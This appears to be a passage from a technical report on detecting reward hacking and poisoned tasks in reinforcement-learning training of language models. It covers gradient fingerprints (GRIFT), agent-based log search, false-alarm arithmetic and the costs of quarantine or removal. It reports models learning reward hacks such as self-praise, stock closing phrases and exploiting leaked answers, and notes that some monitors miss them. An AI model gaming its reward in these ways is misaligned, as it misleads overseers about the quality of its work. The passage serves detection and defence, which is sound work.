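If a tampered task caused a jump, the model's attempts may show what it learned to do. Wang and colleagues examined how their detection agent found the start of reward hacking in training logs. In three successful searches, the agent first sampled attempts from across the whole run and looked for a feature that had become more common. It then measured how often the feature appeared at different steps to find where it rose, and read more attempts from there. In one run, the model had learned to end its answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent identified step 91 as the start, which matched the result from the researchers' own measure.

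An agent in an earlier development run failed because it mainly compared the first and last attempts. It noticed the hack but concluded that it started at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. Timing matters for a poison alarm because a change in behaviour can explain a jump in reward only if the two coincide. Wang and colleagues recommend three pieces of evidence: attempts from before the change in which the feature is rare, a period in which it becomes more common, and later attempts in which it still earns reward.

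Reading a fixed sample was less reliable. The two simpler monitors that missed hacking in three of the six runs had each read three attempts from 16 evenly spaced steps. The better version of the agent read far more, about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost only about five cents at the prices the researchers paid.

People can agree fairly well on whether a response shows a shortcut when they know which one to look for. Five of the researchers independently rated 120 responses for a planted shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant, and all five agreed on 85. A reviewer investigating possible poisoning usually wouldn't know which shortcut to look for, and could mistake a harmless change for evidence of one. The coding agent that raised its alarm about 300 steps early cited growing response length as evidence, although the planted hack was self-praise. Clean training can also make answers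 longer, but the researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs that contained hacking.

Models sometimes use wrong arguments and still earn reward on clean mathematics problems, so bad reasoning after a jump in reward does not prove sabotage. Early uncertainty tends to be higher before a clean first success, but it does not reliably identify individual clean jumps.

For tasks that use software tools, the text may also be an incomplete record of the attempt. The Accio Team points out that the outcome depends partly on files and other stored data that never fully appear in a chat transcript, so its system also records the state of the environment. A developer who saves only the text may be unable to tell why the verifier accepted an attempt.

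### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested a check that doesn't depend only on what the model writes. Their method, GRIFT, computes a gradient for each response, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that response more likely. To save computing, it does this only for small sets of weights added to five of the model's layers. It then compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reader, which was a language model in the experiments, looks at the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks.

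This is consistent with Proposition 4.1, which also applies to gradients, because the gradients only sort the responses into groups. The judgement about which group is bad comes from reading those 32 responses and knowing the task.

The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming tasks with leaked answers, and on multiple-choice logic questions whose answers a model could guess. They measured its performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. GRIFT scored about 80% on the programming and logic tasks, compared with about 60% for TRACE, an existing method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether the model can already give the answer.

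An F1 score does not determine the false-positive rate. If precision and detection rate are both 80%, the false-positive rate is 20% when half of the responses are hacks, but 5% when a fifth are.

A developer would also need to be careful when using GRIFT to check poison alarms. The clustering produces two groups even if every response is honest, so on a clean task the result depends entirely on the judgment of whoever reads the groups. The method became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. After a jump to full marks on a tampered task, nearly all responses may be of one kind, so the developer would probably need to include responses from before the jump.

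None of these studies tested its check on deliberately poisoned tasks. They looked for reward hacking or ordinary faults, and a poisoned task may involve neither. The published error rates are only a rough guide to how often these checks would confirm or dismiss a poisoning alarm.

### A two-stage example

Follow-up checks can remove most false alarms even if they are imperfect. In the illustrative pool, the rule that flags a jump after a plateau raised about 87 false alarms per 1,000 clean tasks. If a follow-up check wrongly condemns 2% of clean tasks, about two of the 87 remain:

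87 × 0.02 = 1.7.

The calculation assumes that errors at the two stages are independent, so a clean task that has raised an alarm is no more likely to fail the check than any other clean task. This assumption fails when one cause can produce errors at both stages. If a clean task has a carelessly written verifier, its reward may jump when the model discovers the flaw, and the task may then fail the held-out tests because of the same flaw. Suppose a tenth of the 87 alarms come from such tasks, and 80% of these and 2% of the rest fail the check. About 8.5 clean tasks per 1,000 then remain under suspicion instead of 1.7.

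The table applies these rates to a million tasks, of which 0.2% are poisoned. It assumes that the reward-curve rule catches 80% of the poisoned tasks and that the check confirms 90% of the poisoned tasks the rule catches.

| Stage | Clean tasks under suspicion | Poisoned tasks under suspicion | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 998,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| After the reward-curve alarm | about 86,800 | 1,600 | 1.8% |
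| After the check, if independent | about 1,700 | 1,440 | 45% |
| After the check, with shared causes | about 8,500 | 1,440 | 14% |

The check also clears 160 of the poisoned tasks that the curves had flagged, so the overall detection rate falls from 80% to 72%. A developer should therefore not treat a cleared task as proven safe.

Checking 88,400 flagged tasks by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take about 22,000 hours. A developer would need to run automatic checks first and have people check only the tasks that remain.

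Grouping tasks with a shared verifier saves work but concentrates the mistakes. If a developer checked the 742 DELTA puzzles separately, a 2% error rate would wrongly judge about 15 clean puzzles to be poisoned on average. A single check for the whole family would have the same average, but with a 98% chance of misjudging none and a 2% chance of misjudging all 742.

### Removal, quarantine and lower sampling

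The simplest response is to remove every task that raises an alarm. In the illustrative pool, this would discard about 9% of all clean tasks, including nearly a third of those that start below a 5% pass rate. Some of the discarded tasks may be among the most useful. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for example, training on the hard tasks with large gains led to higher peak performance than training on those with small gains.

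The loss also depends on when the developer removes the task. With GRPO, a task changes the model most when about half of its rollouts succeed, and the model learns nothing from it once they all do. Removing a clean task halfway through its jump therefore loses valuable training, while removing it after its success rate has settled at 100% loses little. But removing a poisoned task that late also does little good, because the model has already learned from it. To undo that, the developer would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the jump and repeat all the training since.

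Quarantine suspends training on a task until someone has checked it. The Accio Team quarantines attempts when the evidence is incomplete, the grade is ambiguous or the infrastructure has failed, and keeps a count for each source. A clean task loses little training in a short quarantine. If it comes up a dozen times in a four-week run, as in the earlier estimate for Beam, it misses about one visit during a two-day quarantine. With a long backlog of checks, it would lose almost as much training as if it had been removed.

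A developer can also keep the task but sample it less often. Let p be the probability that the task is poisoned, H the harm from continuing to train on it if it is, and C the cost of removing it. If the developer samples it at a share s of the normal rate, and both the harm and the lost training are proportional to the change, the expected cost is

s × pH + (1 − s) × C.

If harm is proportional to how often a task is sampled, the harm from sampling a flagged task less often is a weighted average of the harm from leaving it alone and the harm from removing it, so one of those two options is always at least as good. A lower rate makes sense only if harm is not proportional, or if the extra attempts help the developer decide whether to keep the task. A poison might also do most of its harm in a few attempts, in which case sampling the task less often would offer little protection.

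The general rule is that an alarm merits action when the probability of poison times its harm exceeds the cost of acting:

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

Here H should include only the harm that acting can still prevent. The next table uses invented costs. Continuing to train on a poisoned task does $20,000 of harm, and removing a task costs $1,000 in lost training. A quarantine with a check costs $100, and the check has the error rates from the two-stage example. The developer removes any task that fails the check.

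| Response | Expected cost per task after the reward-curve alarm (p = 1.8%) | Expected cost per task after a check has confirmed the alarm (p = 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the task in training | $360 | $9,000 |
| Sample it at a tenth of the normal rate | $940 | $1,800 |
| Remove it | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quarantine and check it | $170 | $1,420 |

With these losses, removing a task is better than leaving it alone when the probability p that it is poisoned is above 5%. An alarm from the curve alone justifies a check but not removal. If a check confirms the alarm, removing the task is better than checking again, because a second check could wrongly clear a poisoned task.

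The harm from a poisoned task is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If it were $1 million, the threshold for removal would be 0.1%, which is below the 0.2% of tasks assumed to be poisoned. A developer following the rule would then remove every task without looking at any reward curves. A developer who believes the harm is that large has more reason to check every task before training, or to change suppliers, than to adjust an alarm threshold.

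Another possibility is to keep a faulty task and correct what the model learns from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves (Proposition 4.3) that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The opposite labelling again fits the record equally well, and a correction that helps under one labelling does harm under the other. For example, a KL penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't determine whether it moves towards right or wrong answers.

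Audits of accepted answers can supply the missing information. The paper's method makes the errors that audits find less likely, and adjusts each update so that this does not slow the rise in the verifier's acceptance rate. In the digit experiment, the method raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2% when it audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, and the formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every kind of error the model makes. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would be impractical in a run with 100 million rollouts, but for a single flagged task with a hundred rollouts, half of them accepted, it would mean checking about a dozen answers.
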